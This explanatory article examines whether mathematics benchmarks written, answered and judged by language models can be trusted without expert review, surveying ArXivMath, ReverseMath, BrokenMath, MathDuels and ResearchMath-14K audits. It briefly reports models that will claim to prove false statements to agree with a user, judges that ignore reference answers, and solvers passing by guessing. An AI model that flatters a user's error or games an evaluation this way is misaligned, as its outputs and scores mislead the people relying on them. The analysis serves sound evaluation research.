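# Mathematics benchmarks written and checked by language models: can they be trusted without human experts?

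## What makes a benchmark problem valid, and who checks it?

A mathematics benchmark is a set of problems that researchers use to measure how well language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, do mathematics. Each problem normally comes with a reference answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. A model that attempts the problems is called a solver, and its score is the share it gets right. Long-standing examples are GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, goes up to research level.

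People wrote the problems in earlier benchmarks. In many newer ones, language models write the problems, supply the reference answers, and act as judge models, which give verdicts on whether a problem is sound or a response is correct. Only some builders have qualified people check the results. Without this check, wrong verdicts are hard to tell from right ones, and the benchmark still produces a score when verdicts are wrong.

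### Why builders turned to models

Older benchmarks become less useful for comparing the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its best models score near the highest score on record and so close together that the differences could be noise. Of the 60 text benchmarks the paper examined, in mathematics and other fields, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the expected statistical error in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the error. If the best score is 95% and the fifth-best is 92%, the index is about 0.86 on a benchmark of 400 problems, which counts as high, and about 0.48 on one of 10,000, which counts as moderate.

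The figure of 29 is uncertain because it depends on how strongly Akhtar and colleagues chose to let the number of problems shrink the error. Under one alternative choice, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stay in the same band, though their order hardly changes. The formula also includes test size, so the finding that bigger tests saturate less partly follows from the formula itself. It is still plausible, as they argue, that developers keep optimising for a fixed test, the models' scores bunch together, and a small test cannot separate them. Hiding the test problems made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle whether hiding them helps.

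Mathematics benchmarks have quickly become less useful. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the research-level tier of FrontierMath. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent mathematics. They have retired all its competition sets, partly because of saturation and partly because of contamination, the leaking of problems into training data. A model that met a problem in training may recall the answer instead of working it out. In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) automate the writing of problems because public sets leak and people cannot write replacements fast enough.

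Expert checking also takes a lot of time. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of model-written proofs with a human verdict on every step, took more than 500 hours of human effort. For First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, thirty expert reviewers met for two days to grade five systems on ten problems. By contrast, one edition of ArXivMath, a MathArena benchmark whose questions a model extracts from new research papers, requires about $100 in model calls and one day of human review.

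Another option is to use problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer key to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) collects 68 open problems and requires solutions in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a small trusted program checks every step. But GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored 0%, so the results do not help anyone compare models today.

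### Four things that must hold

Whoever writes a problem, four conditions have to hold before a solver's result on it means what it appears to mean.

The problem must be well-posed, meaning that it states everything a solver needs and has exactly one correct answer. This invented problem is not well-posed: "A triangle has sides of length 5 and 7, and the angle opposite the side of length 5 is 40 degrees. Find the triangle's area." Two different triangles fit the description, with areas of about 17.0 and 7.2, so a solver can be marked wrong for finding the one that the author overlooked.

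The reference answer must also be right. The correct answer to "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3?" is 67. An author who adds the 50 multiples of 2 to the 33 multiples of 3, without subtracting the 16 numbers counted twice, will record 83. The benchmark will then mark 67 as wrong and give credit to any solver that makes the same mistake as the author. A problem is defective if it is not well-posed or if its reference answer is wrong.

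Even a sound problem gives a wrong result if the grader rejects a correct answer. If the reference answer for the sine of 45 degrees is √2/2, a program that compares characters will reject 1/√2, which is the same number. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00". Grading errors can outnumber all other faults. When the lab's researchers inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, as graded by a public leaderboard, they found about 30 invalid, 93.3% of them because of grading errors.

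Grading faults also take more work to find, because a reviewer has to read the responses as well as the questions, according to the same group's full paper, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). The paper puts the share of invalid GSM8K questions at about 5%, though the annotations it uses mark 88 of 997, or nearly 9%. Revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. People wrote GSM8K, so these faults are not limited to benchmarks written by models.

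Finally, the problem must test what it claims to test. Suppose a benchmark of mathematical reasoning includes "Find all primes p for which p² + 2 is also prime." Only 3 works, and the proof uses remainders after division by 3. But a solver can try 2, 3, 5 and 7, see that only 3 works, and give the right answer without a proof. The problem is well-posed and the reference answer and grading are correct, but a right answer is weak evidence of reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that questions of this kind can be answered through shortcuts and guesses. On one edition of ArXivMath, GPT-6 Astra presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses, and it is unclear how many of its right answers were also guesses. Contamination violates the same condition, because a model can recall an answer instead of working it out.

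### Validators and graders

Checking these conditions involves two jobs. A validator decides whether a problem and its reference answer are fit to enter the benchmark, and a grader decides whether a solver's response is correct. A language model or a person can do either job, and an ordinary program is sometimes enough for grading. If a validator admits a defective problem, every solver is tested on it. A grading mistake affects only one response at a time, though a grader with a consistent bias can still favour one solver over another.

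When a response and a reference answer disagree, someone has to find the cause. In the expert audit behind *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists first checked whether the problem was well-posed and the reference solution was correct. If not, they recorded a benchmark error. Otherwise, they examined the response to decide whether the solver or the grader had gone wrong. This order is sensible because a mismatch with a wrong reference answer isn't evidence that the solver made a mistake.

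Proof problems are harder to grade than final-answer problems, because the grader has to follow every step of an argument instead of comparing a number or an expression with a reference answer. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, point out that a solution can reach the right final answer through logical gaps and unjustified claims, and that many proof problems have no final answer to compare. They test judge models that score solutions from 0 to 7. The judge sees only the problem and the candidate solution in the "Blind" setting, and also sees a reference solution and a marking scheme in the "Full" setting.

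Having a reference answer matters just as much for grading final answers. With one to compare against, the grader only has to recognise that two expressions are equal, and current models do that very well. On past editions of ArXivMath, the judge model that Dekoninck and colleagues use gave the right verdict on 99.65% of responses.

Without a reference, the judge has to get the standard of correctness from somewhere. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model such a judge as a hidden solver, which works out its own answer and accepts a response if the two match. Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and let ρ be the probability that, faced with a wrong response, the judge has made the same mistake. The judge then accepts right responses at rate c and wrong ones at rate ρ. The chance that it ranks a random right response above a random wrong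 one, counting ties as half, is

½ (1 + c − ρ).

A judge that solves 60% of the problems and never shares an error with the solver scores 0.80 on this measure. If it shares the solver's error 30% of the time, its score drops to 0.65. If it shares the solver's error as often as it answers correctly, its score is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Some answers are easier to judge. A judge can verify a proposed root of an equation by substituting it, without solving the equation. Chen and colleagues restrict their model to single-answer tasks with no marking scheme or outside evidence. Benchmark builders disagree about how much of mathematics allows checks as easy as substitution.

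A judge model may also ignore the reference answer it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this on general question answering by replacing the reference with a wrong one. Grading became much less reliable because the judge models relied on what they had learned in training instead of the reference. This behavior is not a dependable safeguard against bad answer keys, because a judge that overrides the key only when it conflicts with what the judge learned in training does not apply a consistent standard.

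### Errors, agreement and kappa

A judge makes a false acceptance by labeling something wrong as "correct" or "valid", and a false rejection by labeling something right as "wrong" or "invalid". Measuring either error requires knowing the truth independently of the judge.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had that advantage. They used a database to compute the answers to 755 questions about solar cells, collected 4,530 responses from six systems, and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to grade them. When it graded without the reference answers, its verdicts were roughly as follows, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

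| | Response is right | Response is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | Correct acceptance: 640 | False acceptance: 400 |
| **Judge rejects** | False rejection: 284 | Correct rejection: 3,206 |

The judge accepted 400 of the 3,606 wrong responses, a false acceptance rate of 11.1%. Because wrong responses were so common in this test, even this modest rate meant that 38% of the 1,040 responses the judge accepted (top row) were wrong. The false rejection rate was 30.7%.

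The two kinds of error also offset each other in the total. The judge's verdicts imply that the systems were right 23.0% of the time, against a true figure of 20.4%. When Han and colleagues gave the judge retrieved passages from the literature, the implied figure came even closer, at 20.8%, while the judge was still rejecting a third of the right responses. A believable average is therefore poor evidence that the individual verdicts are sound. (The test is harsher than most mathematics, since no judge could recompute these answers without the database.)

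Builders often lack any independent truth, so they report agreement instead: how often two judges give the same verdict. Agreement can be high for uninteresting reasons. Suppose two graders each accept 90 of 100 responses. If they handed out those verdicts at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two graders agree on 84 responses, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is only slightly better than chance.

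The solar-cell judge was correct almost equally often, on 84.9% of responses, but chance agreement there was only about 66%, so its kappa is 0.557. When given the reference answers, the same judge was correct on 99.4% of responses, with a kappa of 0.982.

Researchers measure agreement between marks on a scale with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In a study by Ospanov and colleagues, human annotators reached 0.76 on 48 olympiad solutions, higher than any model. They gave the same mark only 58% of the time, but 85% of their marks were within one point of each other.

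Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy. Two judges that make the same mistakes on the same problems get a kappa of 1. Even disagreements show how little a high agreement figure establishes. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which models set problems for one another. Its two validators made the same keep-or-drop decision on 97.5% of problems, and on the two problems where they chose different answers, each was wrong once.

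### The dispute over human checks

Some benchmark builders think model checks are now good enough. *LemmaBench* (2026), which draws its problems from recent research papers, relies on a judge model to decide whether a statement is self-contained and whether a proof is valid. The argument for this is that checking a proof is usually easier than producing one, and that judges should improve as models do. The paper compares the judge's verdicts with those of about a dozen mathematicians on a few hundred problems, and calls the results preliminary. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that models produce far more research mathematics than experts can read, so a method that needs an expert for every attempt will not scale. *RePro* (2026) also automates validation, but with a stricter filter, keeping a model-rewritten problem only if a proof that passes Lean supports its reference answer.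 It claims full reliability only for the problems that pass this filter.

Others release a problem only after a person has checked it. For *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), an expert re-derived the computation behind every admitted problem and read all 436 in their final form. Automated checks and consensus reviews could flag a problem but never decided the outcome alone, because they flagged too many sound problems.

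For MathArena, Dekoninck and colleagues rely on a judge model to compare final answers with the reference answers. A model also screens each candidate question for ArXivMath, and a human reviewer then reads the questions that pass and corrects them if necessary before they enter the benchmark.

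## How do models write problems, and how many prove defective when experts look?

A model can write a plausible mathematics problem in seconds, but getting a trustworthy reference answer is much harder. Benchmark builders use several methods, each of which rules out some errors but not others. Some take the answer from a research paper, choose it before the model writes the question, or accept one that several models agree on. Others avoid the need for an answer by asking solvers to prove statements that the builders have deliberately made false.

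There are few published expert audits of model-written problems. In the ones described below, reviewers found defects in 0% to 4% of the problems they sampled. These rates may understate the defects, because most of these reviewers only checked the problem statements, and only one audit had experts solve the problems themselves.

### Answers taken from research papers

For ArXivMath, Dekoninck and colleagues take both the question and the answer from a new paper. Since August 2026 the pipeline has had four stages, and GPT-6 Astra carries out the first three:

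1. The model reads the abstracts of recent papers and discards about 95% of them.
2. It reads the full text of each remaining paper and extracts one question, its answer and the passages that support the answer. The question has to include every definition and assumption that a solver needs. If the model finds no suitable question, it can reject the paper.
3. In a separate pass, the model acts as a validator. It sees the question and the supporting passages, and checks that the paper supports the answer, that only one answer is possible, that the question makes sense without the paper, that the result is new, and that the wording does not give the answer away.
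4. A human reviewer checks each remaining candidate and corrects it where necessary.

The August edition has 57 questions, 25 of them from papers that settled an open problem. Each edition gets one day of human review, so a single reviewer working eight hours has at most about eight minutes per question. That is enough to compare a question with the theorem it came from, but rarely enough to check the theorem's proof.

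This method's big advantage is that the model never has to solve the problem, so a gap in its mathematical ability matters less. For example, one question from the December 2025 edition concerns networks of one-way links in which no two points link to each other in both directions and no point has more than four links. It asks for the smallest fraction of the points whose removal is always enough to break every loop. The paper's answer is 3/7, but models answered 2/5 in 89.6% of attempts, so a reference answer chosen by majority vote would have been wrong.

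The main danger is a dropped hypothesis. If the model had left out the condition about links in both directions, the problem would allow three points, each linked to the other two in both directions. Every point would have four links. Removing one point would still leave a loop between the other two, so two of the three must be removed. The true answer would then be at least 2/3, and the benchmark's 3/7 would be wrong even though the paper is right.

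Abstracts often leave out conditions like this. Before August 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote ArXivMath questions from abstracts alone, then added missing assumptions from the full papers. Starting from the full text probably omits fewer assumptions, but a model still decides which ones a solver needs.

A paper can also be wrong. In one experiment, Dekoninck and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol 53 true statements based on recent papers, along with the corresponding false ones. Only four responses misjudged whether a statement was true. All four concerned the same question and cited a 1996 theorem that the new paper had just refuted. Any benchmark question that relied on that theorem would have had a wrong reference answer, and comparing the question with its source would not have exposed the mistake. To limit this risk, the earlier ArXivMath pipeline discarded papers that disclosed AI use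 and checked that the authors had published other work in the field.

### Answers fixed before the question exists

Another approach is to choose the answer first and then write a question that leads to it. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by reversing existing problems. The method hides a randomly chosen number in a problem, adds the original answer as a known fact, and asks for the hidden number. In an invented example, the original problem is "A ball's height after t seconds is 20t − 5t² metres. How high is the ball after 1 second?" and the answer is 15. If the method hides the 1, a model might rewrite the problem as "A ball's height after t seconds is 20t − 5t² metres. After how many seconds is the ball 15 metres high?" The reference answer is the hidden number, 1.

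A validator then attempts the new problem. It can return an answer, report that there is no unique answer, or report that the text reveals the hidden number. A program accepts the problem only if the validator's answer equals the hidden number. Otherwise the method tries again, up to a set number of attempts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash both rewrites and validates the problems.

If the original answer was right and the rewriting changed nothing important, the hidden number is certainly a correct answer, but it may not be the only one. For example, the ball is 15 metres high after 1 second and again after 3 seconds, on its way down. A validator that finds both solutions would report that the answer is not unique. If the validator stops at the first solution, it would return 1, the program would accept the problem, and a grader would later mark a solver wrong for answering 3.

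Errors in the original answer matter less. If the source had wrongly given the height as 16 metres, the ball would not be at that height after 1 second, so a competent validator would not return 1 and the program would discard the problem. The filter also discards sound problems, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because the validator sometimes fails on hard ones. The remaining problems are therefore ones that Gemini 3 Flash solved, which limits their use for testing stronger models.

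The validator may also have memorized the original problem, since the source benchmarks are public. It could then return the hidden number even if the rewritten version has lost a condition and no longer determines the answer. Zhao and colleagues did not test their validator for this, but they found signs of a related problem in solvers. On reversed GSM8K problems, 1.4% of the solvers' answers repeated the answer to the original problem, even though the unknown was now a different quantity. Some of these matches could be coincidences.

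In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) fix a whole solution in advance, not just a number. Their problems cover machine learning and finance, but people who build mathematics benchmarks can still learn from this work because experts checked the actual answers in its audit.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a textbook chapter and builds a solution as a graph. Each node is an intermediate result, and each link is an operation from the chapter that leads from one result to the next. The model then writes a multiple-choice question whose solution follows the graph. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checks whether each step is valid, whether the answer follows, and whether the other options are wrong. If a check fails, the first model repairs the problem and the checks start again, up to a limit.

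The rationale for this design is that checking a written solution is easier than solving a problem from scratch. But the first model still has to work out the solution, and a bad step in the graph can become a wrong reference answer if the validator misses it. The question may also have a second reading that the graph does not cover. In ReverseMath, the model cannot get the hidden number wrong by miscalculating, because the number comes from an existing problem.

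### Answers that models agree on

Fu and colleagues have no answer when they begin. They want problems that target a particular model's weaknesses, and they test the idea on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model each problem in the MATH benchmark five times and kept only those it failed every time. (This filter also keeps any problem with a wrong reference answer, since a solver that gets it right will appear to fail every time.)

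A second program then looked for patterns in the failures and proposed hypotheses, such as that the model does poorly on modular arithmetic and divisibility. Llama itself wrote new problems to fit the best hypotheses. Fu and colleagues removed problems that were invalid, incorrect, incomplete or ambiguous, or that asked for a proof. They got the reference answers from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and checked them through agreement between the models and by hand.

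Checking whether the three models agree catches a slip that only one of them makes, but not a mistake that all three make or an ambiguity that they all read the same way. The manual check is supposed to catch the rest, so the quality of the answers depends heavily on how thorough it is.

The method also asks a model to write problems on the topics it understands least. Fu and colleagues observed that Llama produced more flawed problems when they guided it with the more accurate hypotheses, which point to the areas where it is weakest. This makes the low scores on the resulting problems harder to interpret. Llama solved 9 of the 20 problems (45%) on modular arithmetic and divisibility, compared with 77% of the original MATH benchmark. If it had solved two of the other 11 correctly but been marked wrong because of faulty reference answers, its true score would be 55%.

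### True statements made false

The last approach needs no answer. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) ask models to prove false statements, to see whether they will go along with a user's mistake. They collected more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini turn each one into a false but plausible statement. For example, a problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The altered version asks for a proof that all its roots are real. A model fails if it claims to have proved the altered statement.

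This removes the problem of wrong numerical answers, but the altered statement must be false, and a small change to a true statement may leave it true. For example, x + 1/x is at least 2 for every positive number x. If a model changes "at least 2" to "at least 1", the statement is still true. Changing it to "at least 3" makes it false, but the original theorem alone does not show this. You also need a counterexample, such as x = 1, where the sum is 2.

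This is why Petrov and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the original solution as well as the problem. An International Mathematical Olympiad medalist on the team then compared every altered statement with the original problem and its solution. The medalist reworded statements to make them more plausible and discarded any that were meaningless or too easy to refute.

An error here is worse in one respect than an ordinary wrong answer key, because if an altered statement is still true, a solver that proves it correctly gets the lowest possible mark.

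BrokenArXiv, part of the same MathArena platform as ArXivMath, began with a similar method. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a statement from a paper's abstract and wrote a second version that had to contradict it directly. If the paper is right and the two statements really contradict each other, the second must be false.

One of these statements concerns a puzzle in which pressing a lamp switches it and its neighbours. The true theorem depends on whether a network has an odd or even number of matchings, where a matching is a set of links that share no endpoints. The altered version counts only perfect matchings, which cover every point. A square refutes it, because a square has seven matchings, counting the empty one, but only two perfect ones. The altered statement is certainly false, but refuting it takes very little mathematics, and almost all models found this counterexample.

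Since August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues have used only claims that a new paper refutes, such as a disproved conjecture. The validator sees the whole paper and has to derive its own refutation, and a person then reviews the result. A statement meant to be false is much less likely to be true by accident, because the paper is about why the claim fails. The model still has to state the old claim correctly, because if it drops or adds a condition, the paper's refutation may no longer apply.

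### What reviewers found

The most detailed expert review concerns *ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 14,056 research problems intended mainly for training. Models collected the problems from 1,233 papers, web pages and lists of open problems. GPT-5.5 extracted and rewrote each problem. Claude Opus 4.7 then reread the source, filled in missing definitions and assumptions, and searched later papers to see whether anyone had solved the problem.

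Son and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge 500 random problems before and after the second pass rewrote them. GPT-5.5 found that 164 of the first versions, or about a third, did not make sense without the source. One stated only the assumption that the distance between two curves shrinks to zero and contained no question. After the second pass, the number that did not make sense fell to 29, or 5.8%, although this included seven problems that had made sense before the rewriting. These figures are only a rough guide, because GPT-5.5 had also written the first versions, but they suggest that a single extraction pass often loses context.

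Four doctoral students in mathematics then reviewed problems from the finished set. They rated each statement on its notation, its terminology, its assumptions, the clarity of its goal, and whether it referred to anything missing. In 115 of the 138 reviews, the problem received the top rating on all five. The reviewers left comments in 19 reviews. Most of these suggested clearer notation or presentation, but five reported a specific defect:

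- One statement described a complex Lie group, a type of continuous symmetry group, as a compact real one.
- One claimed that two descriptions were equivalent without an assumption that the equivalence needs.
- One presented two conditions as equivalent when, according to the reviewer, they are not.
- One had lost part of its instruction and said only "or disprove".
- One used a strict inequality where the reviewer wanted a weak one, and the choice affects whether the question is already settled.

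Five defects in 138 reviews is 3.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6% to 8.2%. That interval assumes a random sample, but each student received about 1,000 problems and chose the ones that felt familiar. Students may have been least likely to review problems full of obscure definitions, where a missing definition would matter most. Number theory and arithmetic geometry also account for 99 of the 138 reviews, so the result is weak evidence about other fields.

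Familiarity with a topic can raise or lower the count. Someone who knows the topic well will notice a false equivalence that others would miss, but may also fill in a missing convention without noticing its absence. Son and colleagues warn against treating the frequency of comments as a verified rate of mathematical errors. The students did not try to solve the problems or confirm that the open ones were really open.

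For BrokenMath, a second member of the team independently reviewed 100 of the altered statements and flagged three. Two were almost trivial to refute, and one might have been true because of a mistake in rewording. Petrov and colleagues attribute the low number to the simplicity of the task, since comparing the original and altered statements usually reveals a contradiction. Every model tried to prove the possibly true statement, so the team concludes that it does not affect the ranking. The statement could still make every model look slightly worse than it is.

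After the benchmark's release, three further statements turned out to be true or not provably false. In one, from the All-Russian Olympiad, the alteration had only rephrased the original. In another, from a shortlist for a competition held during US olympiad training, the alteration had weakened a bound, so the claim remained true. The third, from the selection test for China's olympiad team, described a game whose ending rule can be read in a way that makes the claim trivially true. Petrov and colleagues removed all three, leaving 501 problems.

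Three known errors out of 504 is only 0.6%, but others may remain. An olympiad medalist had approved all three with the original problem and solution at hand, though spotting that a statement has merely been rephrased should be one of the easier checks.

Islam and colleagues ran the most informative audit of reference answers. A PhD graduate in machine learning and a PhD student in finance checked a random sample of 10% of the problems. They solved each problem independently, compared their answer with the reference answer, and then read the reference solution. They found an error rate of 3% in machine learning and 0% in both corporate and personal finance.

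These samples were small. The experts spent 118 hours at about 24 minutes per problem, so they checked roughly 295 problems across all three benchmarks, including an additional sample of problems that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly. The 3% in machine learning therefore probably represents no more than four errors. Even if the experts had checked 50 problems and found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%.

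Islam and colleagues point out that their error rates are lower than those other researchers have found in human-written benchmarks, such as 5% for GSM8K. This is encouraging, but different people carried out those audits and may have counted different things as errors. Experts also have less to dispute in a multiple-choice question than in an open-ended one.

Under the original ArXivMath pipeline, automated filters and human reviewers together cut about 200 candidate questions a month to about 30, and about 300 candidates for BrokenArXiv to about 50. The published ArXivMath figures do not separate the effect of human review from that of the filters. Nor is the 85% cut in ArXivMath candidates a defect rate, because the filters and reviewers also removed questions that were trivial, uninteresting or easy to guess from earlier work, and reviewers dropped any question they had doubts about.

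The reviewers also rechecked the questions after models had attempted them, because a model's response sometimes exposed an ambiguity the reviewers had missed. At that stage they removed a question only if they could confirm a serious fault. They avoided rewriting questions because this could favour models that had already seen them.

Dekoninck and colleagues report that Apex, an older MathArena set of very hard competition problems, still contained 24 questions late in its construction, and that closer checking of the questions and their solutions cut this to 12. People wrote those problems, and the builders selected ones that models failed, so this rate does not carry over to ArXivMath. But it shows that a thorough human check can remove half the problems from a set that is almost ready for release.

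A separate experiment gives a rough upper limit on how many ArXivMath answers are wrong before human review. Dekoninck and colleagues had three models each generate 65 questions from September papers and left the questions unreviewed. GPT-6.1 Sol, working without tools, then matched the reference answers in 93% of attempts on its own questions, 90% on Claude Opus 5.5's, and 89% on Gemini 4 Argon's.

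A solver that has not seen the paper is unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance. So probably not many more than a tenth of the reference answers to these questions were wrong, unless the solver and the model that generated the questions tend to make the same mistakes. The share could be much lower, since some of the mismatches must be the solver's own errors. But this estimate covers only wrong answers, not badly posed questions, because a question with a missing condition can still produce a match if the solver guesses what the author meant.

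The four solvers also ranked in the same order on all three sets. This is limited evidence of the sets' quality, because when a reference answer is wrong, every solver usually loses the point for that question and their order stays the same.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It is tempting to combine these results into one defect rate for model-written problems. The audits differ too much for that.

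| Audit | How problems were selected | What reviewers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Reviewers chose familiar ones | The statement alone | 5 specific defects in 138 reviews |
| Petrov and colleagues, second review | A sample of 100 | Whether the altered statement was false and not trivial | 1 possibly true, 2 nearly trivial |
| Petrov and colleagues, after release | Errors that came to light | Whether the altered statement was false | 3 removed, 501 left |
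| Islam and colleagues | A random 10% | The answer and the solution | 3% in machine learning, 0% in finance |

The defects found in ResearchMath-14K and BrokenMath are of different kinds. The five in ResearchMath-14K are cases of unclear or incorrect wording in research problems, while the one in the BrokenMath sample is a competition problem that a model was supposed to make false but that may still be true. The combined rate, 6 out of 238 or 2.5%, therefore would not describe either set.

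The audits also took place at different stages. An expert had already reviewed, reworded and filtered every BrokenMath statement before the second reviewer saw it, so the BrokenMath figures measure what one expert missed. They do not measure how often GPT-5-mini fails to make a statement false, a rate that could be far higher. Islam and colleagues audited problems that had passed only automated checks, so their figures are closer to the defect rate of a pipeline without an expert.

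Most importantly, checking only the statement of a problem cannot detect a wrong reference answer. The earlier question about numbers divisible by 2 or by 3 is clear, so it would get the top rating on all five of Son and colleagues' measures even though its reference answer, 83, is wrong. Checking only the answer can miss a flaw in the question, because an expert may guess the intended meaning of an incomplete question and reach the expected result.

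Only the audit by Islam and colleagues directly measures how often reference answers are wrong, and it covers machine learning and finance. The BrokenMath checks come closest within mathematics, but they test whether a statement is correctly labelled false, which is easier to confirm than the exact value of an unknown quantity. None of these audits had experts solve a random sample of model-written mathematics problems with final answers and report how many reference answers were wrong.

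## Does agreement between models show that an answer is right?

Benchmark builders without an expert to ask often treat agreement between models as a sign that an answer is right. Comparing the models' answers exposes a mistake made by one model but not a mistake they all make, so the value of agreement depends on how often models make the same mistakes.

Xu and colleagues designed MathDuels, the benchmark in which models set problems for one another, to run without human involvement. It therefore relies on comparing the models' answers and on the verdicts of one validator.

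### How MathDuels sets, checks and scores problems

The published run includes 19 models from nine companies. Each model writes 30 problems, divided evenly among six areas of mathematics. It writes each one in three stages:

1. The model receives an area, such as algebra, and writes a prompt for producing a hard problem in it.
2. The same model follows its own prompt and writes a problem with a reference answer, which has to be a single mathematical expression.
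3. The model rewrites the problem one or more times to make it harder.

Every other model then attempts the problem, and a program checks whether each answer is mathematically equal to the author's. If all the answers match, the problem enters the benchmark with no further check. If any differ, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is used as a validator. It is given the problem, the author's answer, and each distinct answer from the solvers with its reasoning. It first checks whether the problem has exactly one well-defined answer, and drops the problem if not. Otherwise it selects one of the candidate answers as correct, and that becomes the reference answer even if the author gave a different one.

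The 19 models wrote 570 problems in total and the validator excluded 11. That left 559 problems with 18 solvers each, or 10,062 results.

Xu and colleagues convert these results into ratings with the Rasch model, a standard statistical model of exam results. It gives each solver an ability s and each problem a difficulty d. The probability that the solver gets the problem right is

1 / (1 + e^(d − s)).

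A solver has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance if its ability is 2 higher than the difficulty. A fitting procedure estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the results. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of the problems it wrote. Its overall rating is the average of its author and solver ratings.

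Without a safeguard, authors could gain from wrong reference answers. If an author's answer is wrong and the validator keeps it, most solvers will appear to fail, and the fitting procedure will rate the problem as very hard. To limit this, Xu and colleagues cap the credit for any problem whose author gave a wrong answer at the average difficulty of the problems that author answered correctly. For example, if that average is 1, a wrongly answered problem with a fitted difficulty of 3 counts as 1, while one with a fitted difficulty of −1 still counts as −1.

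The cap removes the reward for a wrong answer but adds no penalty. It also has an effect only if the validator notices the author's error, and unnoticed errors make problems look hardest.

### A wrong answer that the solvers corrected

The process works well when the author makes a mistake that most solvers avoid. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, wrote a problem in functional analysis, which treats whole functions as single objects. In substance, it reads:

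> Take all complex-valued functions f on the interval [0, 1] for which ∫₀¹ |f(x)|² dx is finite, and let the size of f be ‖f‖ = √(∫₀¹ |f(x)|² dx). The Volterra operator V turns f into its running integral, (Vf)(x) = ∫₀ˣ f(t) dt. Let M be the set of functions f in this space with ∫₀¹ f(t) dt = 0. What is the operator norm of V on M, meaning the supremum of ‖Vf‖ over all f in M with ‖f‖ = 1?

DeepSeek's own answer, 2/√(5π), is wrong. The running integral u = Vf starts at 0, and it also ends at 0 because f integrates to zero over the whole interval. The slope of u is f, which has size 1. So the right answer is the largest size a function can have if it starts and ends at 0 and its slope has size 1.

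The best choice is half a sine wave, u(x) = (√2/π) sin(πx). Its slope is √2 cos(πx), which has size 1, and u has size 1/π. The Poincaré inequality, a standard result, shows that no other function does better. The correct answer is therefore 1/π, or about 0.318.

Fifteen of the 17 models evaluated on this problem answered 1/π, and the validator replaced DeepSeek's answer with theirs. If the original answer had been kept, the benchmark would have marked all 15 wrong.

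Another correction is easier to confirm. Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem about counting the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 in which no two numbers differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Its answer was 199, and the validator changed it to 98. There are only 4,096 subsets to check, and 98 is correct.

These cases show that a model can write a sound problem without being able to solve it, and that other models can supply the correct answer. The corrections worked because the other models did not make the same error as the model that wrote the problem.

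### What the design leaves unchecked

MathDuels doesn't run its validator on a problem if every solver's answer matches the author's. About 39% of the valid problems (some 218) ended up with every solver marked right, and nearly all of these must have skipped validation. An error that all 19 models share, or an ambiguity they all resolve the same way, would go unnoticed.

These errors hardly affect the ranking, since every solver gets the same undeserved point. They would matter more if the benchmark were used to measure how much mathematics models can do rather than to rank them. The ranking suffers more when the author and most solvers share an error and only a few solvers are right. The validator does check such a problem, but it has to accept the minority's answer over a wrong one supported by arguments from many models.

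The validator also has to choose among the submitted answers and cannot supply its own. If none of them is right, it can only drop a sound problem or approve a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues' formal definition limits the candidates to the solvers' answers. Taken literally, it would exclude a right answer that only the problem's author had found.

MathDuels could easily miss the right answer to a question like ArXivMath's about breaking every loop in a network. The correct answer is 3/7, but models usually answered 2/5. If a model had written that question for MathDuels and made the same mistake, the validator might have seen 3/7 from only one model, or from none.

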